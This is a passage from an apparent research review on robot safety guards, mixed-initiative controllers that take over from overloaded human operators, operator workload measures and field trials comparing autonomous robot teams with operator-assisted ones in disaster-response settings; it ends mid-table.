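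While the robot climbed out of the car, the team switched fall detection off and relied entirely on an operator to handle any failure. The robot touched the car in many places, and the software could not locate the robot well enough to choose a safe response. The robot got out successfully all four times at the event, including in rehearsal and a battery test, so the team never learned how well an operator would have handled a failure.

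### Fourteen points out of sixteen

WPI-CMU's robot completed seven of the eight tasks on each day, scoring 14 of a possible 16 points, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. It failed the drill task both times, once because of a program design error and once because of the broken forearm. WPI-CMU was the only team in the Finals whose robot tried every task, never fell and never needed physical rescue.

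The safety code is only one possible reason the robot didn't fall. Boston Engineering links the absence of falls to the knee cameras, which no other Atlas team had. The slow walk also gave the software and the operators more time, and the operators had practised for months. The safety code worked in the two incidents, but with one robot and two scored runs, we can't tell how much it contributed to the perfect record.

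A similar guard on another team's Atlas provides some independent support. The team, from the Florida research institute IHMC, finished second. When the capture point was about 2 centimetres off during arm movements, the operator heard beeps that sped up as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms and cleared the queued movements. IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that the two features prevented some falls when the robot pushed too hard against a wall or a fixed object.

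Unlike a freeze alone, the beep warns the operator while there is still time to correct the problem. It also makes the freeze easier to understand when it comes. IHMC said the guard greatly reduced the demands on the operator's attention. The operator no longer had to preview every movement and check it three times for collisions, for example when reaching for a drill near a wall. These are the team's own impressions, not backed by a workload score. An operator who checks less also depends more on the guard working.

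### Operator errors in the top six teams

After the contest, WPI-CMU asked the other teams what had gone wrong in their runs, partly because of a dispute within Carnegie Mellon. The university had also entered CHIMP, a robot that moved on tracks and was not supposed to fall. CHIMP's operators had tried to go as fast as possible. It fell, and its two runs were very different, while WPI-CMU's two-legged robot did about the same on both days. Some people argued that CHIMP would have been just as consistent if it had gone as slowly as the WPI-CMU robot.

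Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report the answers in a longer paper, *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* All of the top six teams reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset (when people physically intervened). There was no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast to control. Instead, trying to do the tasks quickly seems to have led the operators to make mistakes.

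IHMC's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), describes two falls on the team's first day. Its Atlas robot had trouble stepping forward and down because the ankle of its rear leg reached the end of its range. The team had a walking setting for such steps that leaned the robot forward and raised its body, but on the cinder blocks the operators did not realise that the next step needed it. The ankle hit its limit and the robot fell backwards. It fell again on the stairs because the team was short of time and rushing, the stair-climbing code had a bug, and the robot was swaying, probably because of damage from the first fall.

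On the second day, IHMC slowed down and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The team also had a co-pilot, who called out reminders from a checklist based on mistakes made during practice. Software could in principle have done some of the co-pilot's work. The ankle's range was known and the step was planned in advance, so a check could have blocked the step until someone selected the right setting. A guard like WPI-CMU's, which reacts to a push on a robot with both feet on the ground, would probably not have helped.

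Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking that the robots were the problem. They concluded that operators were the source of the robots' good performance and of many of the failures, and they considered operator error the biggest threat to stability and performance. They recommend interfaces that prevent mistakes, limit the damage or let the operator undo them, and that show as few options as possible. Their ideal interface would perhaps have a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

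This does not mean the robots should have done without operators. Operators marked the valve or the drill in a camera image, and most teams' software then worked out its exact position. All the Atlas robots balanced automatically, and software planned their walking, which a person could correct. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Boston Engineering found little correlation between how much autonomy a team used and how well it did, even though DARPA had designed the contest to favour autonomy.

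Practice and preparation were more clearly linked to success. Among highly trained teams, those that simulated a movement before sending it to the robot were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, also found that teams performed better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and combined several kinds of sensor data in one view. A simulation can catch a bad plan before anything moves, but only if its model is right. Boston Engineering saw robots try to grasp a valve that was actually beside the hand, because the operator was working from an old scan. A simulation would not have predicted WPI-CMU's broken forearm either, so the robot needed a guard that responded to what was happening at the time.

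### How far the evidence reaches

The self-reports have obvious weaknesses because teams took part voluntarily and decided for themselves what had gone wrong. A team may find it easier to blame a hurried operator than a design it spent years on, or the reverse. All of the top six teams had major operator errors, but this doesn't show that such errors lowered a team's ranking. We would need comparable figures for lower-ranked teams, which may have made just as many mistakes or never got far enough to make them.

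The tasks were also much more predictable than a real disaster. Teams knew in advance what kind of door handle, valve and car to expect, and practised on replicas. Even so, small differences caused trouble. One team reported problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The people who built an interface usually also operated it, so the contest provides no evidence about how first responders would react to a robot that froze. Atkeson and colleagues say that none of the robots could have coped with a site as difficult as Fukushima.

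The slow pace is a more basic limit. WPI-CMU's first run ended about 30 seconds before the hour was up. A robot that moves slowly, with its weight over its feet, can stop at almost any point, but one that walks faster relies on its next step to catch its weight, so it may have to finish that step before it can stop safely.

A freeze also depends on someone being available to take over. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost communications for at least six minutes while the robot stood in front of the stairs. The only harm was the delay. As Atkeson and colleagues understand it, CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the car, although software could easily have stopped the vehicle. They say they should have prepared automatic responses for such failures too. Holding a pose is a sensible default for a standing robot, but a moving vehicle should brake instead.

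IHMC continued to work on Atlas until August 2016, and one result addresses the kind of bad step that WPI-CMU's operators had caught. After putting a foot down, the robot shifts its weight around to test whether the ground supports the whole foot. If part of the foot is unsupported, the software balances the robot on the rest, using the upper body if necessary. The real robot walked over the edges of tilted cinder blocks this way, but only in a laboratory with good lighting and uninterrupted communications. IHMC planned to study more disaster scenarios and power-plant inspection next, and wrote that its robots still had quite a way to go before they could move as well as people.

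## Robots that take over when the operator is overloaded

WPI-CMU's freeze left the operator to decide what to do next, which works only if the operator has attention to spare. In a real search, the operator may be marking a victim's position on a floor plan, answering the radio or failing to keep up. A group at the University of Birmingham has built a series of controllers for this situation. In *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, a doctoral thesis funded by the British Ministry of Defence, Chiou (2017) describes the aim as software that can take control of certain functions when the operator suffers from high workload, anxiety or distraction.

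The controllers are mixed-initiative, so either the operator or the software can change the level of autonomy. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the use of mixed initiative in human-robot teams to 1997, when researchers applied it to tasks in which people and robots trade control. The robot's software can't observe overload directly, so it has to infer it from something it can measure. The Birmingham group first used the robot's progress, then added the direction of the operator's head, and later an estimate of where the operator wants to go.

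### A button for the operator

Before letting software switch levels, the group tested a system in which only the operator could do so. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 24 people drive a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. In one part of the maze, the experimenters added noise to the laser readings, which made the robot's automatic driving worse. In another, they showed the operator ten cards with pairs of 3D shapes and asked whether each pair was the same shape rotated or two mirror images.

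Each operator drove once with the joystick, once by clicking destinations on a map, and once with a button that switched between the two. They did significantly better at the driving task when they could switch than with either method alone. Their switching habits varied widely. Chiou mentions one operator who switched 37 times in a run, briefly taking over at sharp corners where he thought the robot drove badly.

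An operator who is too busy to drive may also be too busy to press the button that hands control to the robot, and the button doesn't work when the radio link is down. The next controller therefore also let the software start the handover.

### Comparing the robot with an ideal driver

The speed-based controller of Chiou and colleagues works in four steps:

1. The operator enters a goal on the map. A planner that knows only the map, with no sensor noise or unexpected obstacles, continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards that goal.
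2. The software subtracts the robot's actual forward speed from this ideal speed to get an error.
3. It smooths the error, so that a brief pause counts for little.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot is not reversing, the software switches control. It takes over from the operator, or hands the robot back if the automatic driving is the one falling behind.

The smoothing formula is:

smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

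The robot can only speed up gradually, which limits the error to 0.1 metres per second. If the robot stands still when it should be moving, the smoothed error rises from zero to above 0.07 after 20 readings. The team chose 0.07 by replaying the runs from the 2016 experiment and looking for the settings that best matched the moments when operators pressed the button.

Control switched far too often in a pilot test with a simple cut-off at 0.07, so the team replaced the cut-off with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. A smoothed error of 0.07 is medium to a degree of 0.67 and large to a degree of 0.25, so control does not switch. At 0.075 the degrees are 0.33 and 0.5, and control switches. Reversing is an exception because a driver who is backing up is probably already getting out of trouble.

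The error shows that the robot is making poor progress, but not why. The controller is designed on the assumption that whichever of the operator and the robot is not driving would do better, and that the operator is willing to take or give up control. It announces each switch with a spoken message, a notice on the screen and the alarm used for engine failure in aircraft.

Sixteen of the participants from 2016, mostly male students in their early twenties, came back seven months later to drive the same maze with the new controller. They did one run in which both they and the software could switch, and another in which only the software could.

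| Average per run | Only the operator switches (2016) | Either switches | Only the software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time for a set of shape cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Participants were significantly faster and reported significantly less workload when the software could switch. But they had already driven the maze and done the shape task in 2016, and practice may explain much of the improvement. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four of the 16 people it made none. Roughly one takeover seems unlikely to have saved 44 seconds. Knowing that the software could step in may have helped, because most participants trusted it to do so while they looked at the cards. One said that if they neglected the robot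 completely, "at least it will do something meaningful."

### The conflict for control

The group then tested a real robot in less controlled conditions. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas off a corridor in the university's computer science building. Each area contained a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After each area, the operator had to draw the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. The researchers narrowed one office doorway with a box that was not on the map. There were also two problems they had not planned, as shiny surfaces disturbed the laser and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

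This time, the order of the methods varied from person to person, so practice could not favour one of them. Operators took 366.3 seconds on average with the joystick alone, 327.9 when they could switch modes with a button, and 349.5 with the mixed-initiative controller, which let the software switch modes too. The button was significantly faster than the joystick alone, but the mixed-initiative controller was not significantly different from either. Workload scores were 38.9 with the joystick alone, 25.9 with the button and 29.9 with the mixed-initiative controller.

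Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to the conflict for control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it or see it in better light, and others were manoeuvring past the box. The software's goal was still the centre of the room, so it detected a lack of progress and took over. The operator, who had not finished, took control back. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before it could switch again, but this did not prevent the conflict, because an inspection or a tight manoeuvre takes longer.

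The switch counts fit this account. Operators switched 9.1 times per run when only they could switch. With the mixed-initiative controller there were 15.1 switches per run, of which the software made 3.4, so the operators made about 11.7. Their 2.6 extra switches are roughly what one would expect if they reversed most of the software's takeovers. Runs with more takeovers also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), but this might only mean that struggling operators triggered the software more often.

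Participants said they generally trusted the controller because it sometimes switched at sensible moments, but they found it intrusive and felt they could not drive freely. A few thought it redundant because the button was easy to use. When operators changed their plan, they had no quick way to tell the robot, so the controller overruled commands that were neither dangerous nor mistaken.

### A camera on the operator

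The speed-based controller can also hand the robot to an operator who is busy with something else, for example when sensor noise slows the automatic driving. Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2020), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, tried to prevent this with an ordinary webcam on top of the screen. A neural network estimates how far the operator's head is turned left or right. The software then smooths the estimate and compares it with readings from a pilot test of people who were or were not looking at the screen. The team preferred this to eye tracking, which usually needs special equipment.

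The result is a measure of cognitive availability, meaning whether the operator's attention is free for driving. It has priority over the speed error, because the software goes through its rules in order and the first one that applies decides:

1. If the operator is not facing the screen, the robot drives itself. If it is already doing so, it carries on.
2. If the operator is facing the screen and the speed error is small or medium, nothing changes.
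3. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, control switches.
4. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, nothing changes.

Suppose an operator is steering down a corridor and turns to the floor plan to mark a victim, with one thumb still pushing the stick forward. The robot keeps moving at about the right speed, so the speed error stays small and the older controller does nothing, even with an unmapped pillar ahead. With the webcam, the first rule applies as soon as the smoothed head reading moves out of range, and the robot starts driving itself while still moving. It continues to drive itself after the operator looks up, until the operator presses the button or the robot's progress falters.

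Suppose the operator is trying to steer, read a gas level and follow two voices on the radio. Their head is facing the screen, so the software treats them as available. If they stop driving, the speed error grows and the robot takes over, as it would have without the webcam. If they drive briskly towards a wall, the speed error stays small, so the second rule leaves them in control. If the robot was driving itself and ran into difficulty, the software would hand control to an operator who can't cope with it.

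Head direction is therefore only a rough indicator of attention, and it does not measure overload. It can also misclassify an attentive operator as absent, for example when the operator turns to a second monitor to check the robot's tilt.

Eight people compared the webcam controller with the speed-based one in a simulated arena 24 metres square. They counted cardboard boxes at a series of points while doing the shape task, and this time the laser noise and the shapes overlapped. The speed-based controller sometimes returned control to participants in the middle of the shape task, which some said frustrated them. The researchers did not observe this with the webcam controller.

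However, none of the differences was statistically significant. Driving times were almost identical, at 242 seconds without the webcam and 243.5 with it. With the webcam, workload fell from 34.9 to 30.4, switches fell from 6.4 to 5.5, and correct answers to the shape task rose from 7.6 to 8.5. All three changes are in the hoped-for direction, but individual workload scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 15 to 17 points) that a gap of 4.5 could easily occur by chance with only eight people. The interruptions were also short, so the webcam had little opportunity to help.

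### Guessing where the operator is going

The webcam doesn't help when the operator is looking straight at a hazard sign and driving towards it. Chiou and colleagues had suggested that software should try to predict the operator's goal. If the software can infer that the operator is heading for the sign, it no longer has to treat slow progress towards the middle of the room as a reason to take over.

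*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a controller called HierEMICS that combines such an estimate with information about the operator's attention. It ranks its seven rules by how critical the situation is. Thirteen people from a university tried it in simulation and compared it with the speed-based controller.

| Average per participant | Speed-based controller | HierEMICS |
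|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Observed conflicts for control | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Switches started by the robot | 11.62 | 5.54 |

Across 13 people, these averages amount to 16 collisions with the speed-based controller and three with HierEMICS. The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for this difference, which would not be significant. But it also reports a Z value of −2.266, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023 in a two-sided test. The printed p-value is probably missing a zero, so the reduction in collisions is probably significant.

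Conflicts and robot-initiated switches of control both fell by about half. There were 0.85 conflicts per robot-initiated switch with the speed-based controller and 0.86 with HierEMICS. HierEMICS seems to have reduced conflict by taking control less often, and operators were apparently just as likely to contest it when it did. Fewer takeovers are still an improvement, because unnecessary ones waste time and frustrate operators, but the similar ratios suggest that the software had not become much better at choosing moments the operator would accept.

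The comparison can't show whether the attention reading or the goal estimate reduced collisions, because HierEMICS has both and the older controller has neither. Fewer collisions are a good reason to use such a controller. But it was originally meant to relieve an overloaded operator, and the experiment provides no clear evidence that it does, because workload did not change significantly.

### Measuring overload from driving, heartbeat and eyes

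A more direct estimate of overload might come from how the operator handles the joystick. Chatzithanos, Nikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Fessonia*, start from the assumption that overloaded people make more abrupt corrections, so their commands become harder to predict. The software extrapolates each command from the last few and records how far off the prediction was. It sorts these errors into nine ranges, scaled to the operator's own normal driving, and calculates how widely they spread:

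entropy = −(p₁ log₉ p₁ + p₂ log₉ p₂ + … + p₉ log₉ p₉)

Each *p* is the share of errors in one range. The entropy is 0 if all the errors fall into the same range, about 0.32 if they divide equally between two ranges, and 1 if they spread evenly over all nine. As an operator improves with practice, the software narrows the ranges, because otherwise a skilled operator's entropy might stay low even under heavy load.

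Three people tested the method in simulation. Their average entropy was 0.15 when they only had to drive, 0.21 when the robot was twice as fast, 0.35 when they counted down from 500 in threes, and 0.45 when they had to press buttons on request. The four conditions ranked in the same order for all three people.

Using it to trigger a takeover would be harder. The software produces a reading every 2.5 seconds and averages five readings, so a change takes 12.5 seconds to show fully in the average. A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second travels five metres in that time. The team also set the alarm at 0.6, well above the mean of 0.45 in the most demanding condition, so it would miss much of the overload that the experiment created. The team does not report how many overloaded periods the alarm caught or how many alarms were false.

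In these tests the alarm only played a soft ping and displayed a warning. The three people's entropy then fell by roughly a fifth, after about 5, 10 and 17 seconds. But the researchers had told them to drop the button task whenever the warning appeared, so their driving would probably have become smoother anyway. Chatzithanos and colleagues acknowledge that a warning might add to stress in a real emergency, and that high entropy might reflect fatigue instead of workload.

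Other signals of an operator's workload can come from the body. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, recorded heart rate, blinking and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. When they made the work harder by separating two cooperating operators, the average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 38.2 to 57.7 and skin conductance from 6.5 to 8.2 microsiemens. Heart rate and blinking also increased.

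These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether software could recognise that a particular person is overloaded at a given moment. The paper gives no accuracy or delay for that. It cites earlier work in which skin conductance alone identified a person's trust in a robot with 69 percent accuracy during safety-critical handovers. Trust is different from overload, but if overload were as hard to detect, almost a third of the judgements would be wrong.

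Even a much better detector would cause unnecessary takeovers. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 10 percent of a mission, and the software is right 90 percent of the time whether the operator is overloaded or not. In 100 moments, it would detect nine of the ten overloaded ones but also raise a false alarm in nine of the other 90, so half of its takeovers would be mistakes. A false alarm that only changes the colour of an icon does little harm, so a weak signal is better suited to adjusting the display than to taking control from the operator.

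### Negotiating or asking first

The Birmingham controllers act first, and the operator can object afterwards. Chiou and colleagues suggest negotiation as a gentler way to transfer control: an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could decline to hand over, and the software could insist if the situation were critical. The group later tested a negotiating controller against the speed-based one. The negotiating controller avoided conflicts over control, and its users had fewer collisions and found it less intrusive.

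A negotiation needs some way to end. In *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann, whose robot accompanies patients to examination rooms, explain that negotiation theory traditionally uses deadlines to bring about agreement, but that many technical applications have no natural deadline. A rescue robot sometimes has an obvious one. If it is moving at 0.2 metres per second towards a wall one metre away, the robot and its operator have five seconds to agree. There is no deadline, and little reason for the robot to take over, when it is standing in an open room while the operator studies a sign.

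The robot could also ask the operator before taking over. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), existing rules for transferring control weigh the quality of the decision against delay and the effort of coordination, and similar models calculate whether missing information is worth asking for. For example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the operator has stopped on purpose, that an unwanted takeover wastes 20 seconds, and that a question takes 4 seconds to read and answer. Taking over without asking wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds on average, which is longer than the question takes, so the robot should ask. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected waste is 2 seconds and the robot should take over without asking.

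Asking the operator is less worthwhile when they really are overloaded, because the question adds to their load and the answer may come late or not at all. Asking is therefore most useful for resolving the mistaken takeovers that annoyed the Birmingham volunteers. If the operator doesn't respond within a time limit, the software needs a default action.

### Who should start the switch

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) had people drive a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. In one condition the operator decided when to switch between driving and monitoring, and in the other the robot decided. People worked more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot decided, but their situation awareness was worse.

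The Birmingham maze experiment also recorded the lowest workload when only the software could switch. But a takeover can make the next few minutes harder, because it usually ends with the operator driving again, now with less situation awareness. If the robot has moved two rooms further on and then gets stuck, the operator has to work out where it is and what is around it before doing anything useful.

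In the second study, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined when people choose to help a robot that is already driving itself. They showed 27 staff and doctoral students from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. At some point in each, the robot got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could step in once per recording by placing a waypoint on the map. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

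The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The five experienced operators gave the robot more time to free itself, and pointed it away from the trouble when they stepped in. Robots explored significantly more with help from experienced or intermediate operators than they did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and in some cases reduced the area covered. In one of the four tunnels, where the robot had no serious difficulty until late in the mission, it did better without help.

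Operators' confidence was a poor guide to who should be in charge. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators at 6.8, while those in between rated theirs at 4.2, though only 19 people answered this question. If software asked operators whether they were sure of a command, novices would probably say yes with confidence, even though their judgement helps least.

These results concern people who help robots, but the same problem arises when a robot takes over from a person. A controller that hands control to the operator whenever it drives poorly assumes that the operator will do better, which was not true of the novices. A takeover threshold that suits a beginner may interrupt an expert who is deliberately waiting. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating operators' expertise from their behaviour and adjusting the robot's autonomy to match, but with only five experienced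 people in the study, they could describe only roughly which signs of expertise the software should detect.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask explicitly for help. All but two, who had no preference, were willing to respond to a request. The more experienced operators were more willing to step in without being asked.

### A better screen or a second person

Giving the operator less to work out alone can also reduce overload, without any takeover. Kenan and colleagues tested this with eight pairs of people in a simulated nuclear power plant. One person flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find a radioactive source, turn a valve to shut it off and bring a dummy to safety. Each pair worked side by side with a shared display, apart with the same shared display, and side by side with separate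 screens showing only their own robot's camera view.

| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 292.8 s | 351.6 s | 385.1 s |
| Collisions per run | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Situation awareness (correct answers) | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Pairs sitting together had far fewer collisions when they used a shared display instead of separate screens, but their workload was not significantly different. Separating the two people raised workload by almost 20 points even though they could still see everything on the display, presumably because they had to say aloud what they could otherwise have pointed at.

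Collisions fell from 3.3 to 0.9 without control being taken from any operator. That drop is as striking as any the takeover controllers achieved, but the figures can't be compared directly because the tasks were different and the robots in this study never drove themselves. The experiment also had no single-operator condition, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a second person. Murphy and Burke's comparison of one operator with two is better evidence of that effect, though it concerns finding victims rather than steering.

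Adding a second person, unlike adding software, takes someone away from other rescue work, and at a large disaster there may be nobody to spare. Two people in the same truck also lose the radio link at the same moment. A colleague or a better screen can keep an operator from becoming overloaded, but neither can drive the robot once it is out of contact.

### Whether first responders have tried it

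No first responders operated the robots in these experiments. The Birmingham studies used mostly university volunteers, and the other experiments whose participants were described used mainly students, research staff or people who were not professional operators. All the driving was simulated except in the one search of the computer science building.

*Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (Frering, Eder and colleagues, 2022) describes a firefighting robot with an arm, developed with the professional fire brigade in Graz, Austria, and a manufacturer of firefighting equipment. Its software would use signals such as reaction time and gaze to estimate the operator's cognitive load and trust without interrupting the work, then adjust the display and the level of autonomy accordingly. The robot would also lower its autonomy when it was unsure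 that it could handle a situation. The team planned to collect data from experienced rescue operators, but the paper reports no trials with them.

Professionals might respond differently from students. They are used to working under pressure, so a workload that makes a student's steering erratic may not show in theirs. A firefighter who looks away from the screen to brief a commander is still doing their job, and might welcome a robot that keeps going in the meantime. But professionals as wary of new technology as those at KHG may have less patience than a student volunteer with a robot that takes control while they are reading a hazard sign. Protective gear could also affect the sensor readings. A respirator or helmet could interfere with a webcam that estimates head direction, and three layers of gloves, as worn at Fukushima, would change how anyone moves a joystick.

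## Sixteen search missions with and without an operator

Most of the takeover experiments put a student in charge of one simulated robot. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, used teams of real robots and expert operators. It reports 16 missions lasting ten hours in total. Twelve were controlled missions used for the comparison, and in half of these the rules barred the operator from steering at all. The other four took place in a cave, always with an operator.

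### The contest behind the study

The missions copied the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 in a cavern in Kentucky. The challenge tested searching, unlike DARPA's earlier humanoid contest. In the main scenario DARPA describes, a small team is about to enter an unknown underground site, such as a collapsed mine, and quickly needs to understand the conditions inside. Robots looked for mannequins representing survivors and for objects such as phones, ropes, helmets and drills.

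A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. The final allowed only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so teams had few to spare for wrong guesses. According to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, CSIRO's team and the winner each found 23, and CSIRO lost the tie-break because its last report came slightly later.

CSIRO's operator could steer a robot by joystick, set waypoints, leave the robots to explore on their own, or use "directed autonomy". In directed autonomy, the robots divided the exploration by bidding for tasks, and the operator could add a task or mark an area as a priority.

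When the pandemic forced DARPA to cancel the contest's cave round, CSIRO held its own in the Chillagoe caves in Queensland. *Exploring QLD caves autonomously with our robot fleet* (2020), from CSIRO's Data61, lists three tracked robots and two drones. Over four one-hour runs, the team found 16 of 44 objects, and the operator steered by hand for a total of less than nine minutes. Robinson and colleagues designed the controlled missions to test whether the robots needed an operator.

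### How the comparison worked

The 12 controlled missions took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane, on a course with a tunnel, ramps, stairs, rocks and loose ground. Each lasted 30 minutes, with 16 objects to find. Most used two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Two used a second Spot. The team rearranged the fences and barrels each day to create new passages and dead ends.

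In six missions the operator could intervene at any time. In the other six, the operator launched the robots and then had to leave them alone, even if they got stuck. "Full autonomy" here means that the robots drove and chose where to search on their own. The operator still checked their pictures before reporting an object, because the detection software raised many false alarms.

Only two operators took part, both men aged 35 to 40 with about 100 previous runs each on the system. Each always did the mission with intervention first, then watched the robots attempt the same course alone.

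A safety observer followed every robot on foot and could press an emergency stop if the robot was about to injure a person or damage itself, a building or an object. Robinson and colleagues counted these stops as safety events, along with one fall that happened without a stop.

### What the operator added

| Missions | Objects found with operator | Objects found by robots alone | Safety events with operator | Safety events with robots alone |
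|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 79 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper gives the robots' total as 81, which seems to include two objects that they found in Mission 8 after time had run out.)

Seven of the 11 extra objects come from a single pair of missions. In Mission 6, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the robots explored little beyond it. One operator thought that a little manual driving or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. But on the same course in Mission 8, the robots found 14 objects without help. In three of the six pairs, the operator made no difference to the score. The operator seems to have been useful mainly as a safeguard against the robots getting stuck, which was rare but greatly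 reduced the number of objects they found.

Teams with an operator also covered about 17,700 square metres, compared with 15,900 for the robots alone, and made their first find after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, versus 3 minutes 2 seconds.

Helping the robots put more strain on the operators, who rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. They were also slower to look at what the robots had found, which would have kept a real survivor waiting longer. In Mission 1, a robot photographed the mannequin 43 seconds after the start, but the operator did not open the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission. In Mission 2, the robots took over four minutes to find the same mannequin, but the operator looked at the picture less than three minutes later. On average, the operators took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a find when they were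 directing the robots and 1 minute 8 seconds when they were not. They may have been quicker in the second run partly because they had just searched the same course.

### What operators did when they stepped in

The operators rarely used the joystick. Directed autonomy took up 70 percent of mission time, and manual driving averaged about two minutes per mission. The paper gives manual driving's share of mission time as 7.6 percent in one place and 1.25 percent in another. Most interventions sent a robot to an unexplored area sooner than it would have gone by itself. Operators also drove robots through tight gaps and steered two robots apart when they came too close. After one robot had explored a playground that the operators considered dangerous, they kept the other robots out.

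While operators steered one robot by hand, they neglected the others. One operator explained that if one robot needed help at a door while another had to be driven up a hill, he would have to choose between them.

Some interventions had more to do with the operator than with the robot. One operator said he had wanted to step in more because earlier robot trouble had put him in a bad mood. In a cave run outside the 12 missions, the operators did not trust the software, so they took over by hand and, in their words, "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would rely on the software more.

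### Why the robots alone had more trouble

Robinson and colleagues write that nearly all the higher-risk events happened when the robots were alone, because the operators could neither prevent the events nor react quickly. The fall in Mission 2 fits this explanation. The operator watched the Spot walk into a grassy area and later said he would have moved it away, which might have kept it upright. In the same mission another robot got caught on equipment, and in Mission 6 one pulled on a temporary fence.

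But the paper's count does not support "nearly all", since there were three safety events without intervention and two with it. The two with an operator were not obviously milder, since one robot fell into a ditch and an observer stopped another as it tried to climb a steep ramp. Each condition had 19 robot runs of 30 minutes, so there was one event per 190 minutes of robot time without intervention and one per 285 minutes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives 371 and 563 minutes, about twice as long, but the ratio is almost the same.

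The operators also had less reason to guard against danger than they would in a real search. One said he did not concentrate much on the robots' safety "because I know there's people watching them".

### Dangers the operator could not see

The interviews are at least as relevant to refusal as the scores. Even after 100 runs, the operators admitted that they often did not know whether a robot was in danger. After Mission 9, one said that no robot had been in a precarious position "as far as I know". Another comment, about working in an unfamiliar environment, was "I would not have adequate situation awareness to protect the robot".

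Part of the problem was that the screen lacked information about the robot. An operator could not tell directly that a motor had failed, and found out only when he next checked that robot and noticed that it had not moved. That could take a while with three or four robots to look after, so he asked for something more like an alert system.

Terrain was the other difficulty. One operator knew from experience that a Spot could trap a foot in the gaps between large rocks and fall, but the robot's map was too coarse to show the danger. He wanted a finer map so that he could tell the robot when a place was "more dangerous than it knows". On unfamiliar ground, he wanted the robot to warn him when an area might be dangerous so that he could keep it out.

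### An alert that learns when to interrupt

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) later tested part of that wish in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, using a Spot robot running exploration software from the same contest. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised the robot outdoors while checking pictures of objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from software that had learned when to ask for help.

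The fixed rule called for help when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. The learned version tracked the robot's movement, its progress and the obstacles around it, then estimated whether asking or carrying on would turn out better. It learned from 134 simulated missions. When an operator's help led to more exploration, it received this reward:

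reward = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−growth in explored area))

A growth of 1 earns 8.3 points and a growth of 3 earns 10.5, out of a maximum of 11, so the software learned mainly to ask for help when help was likely to work at all. It lost a point if it asked, nobody helped, and the robot made progress anyway.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
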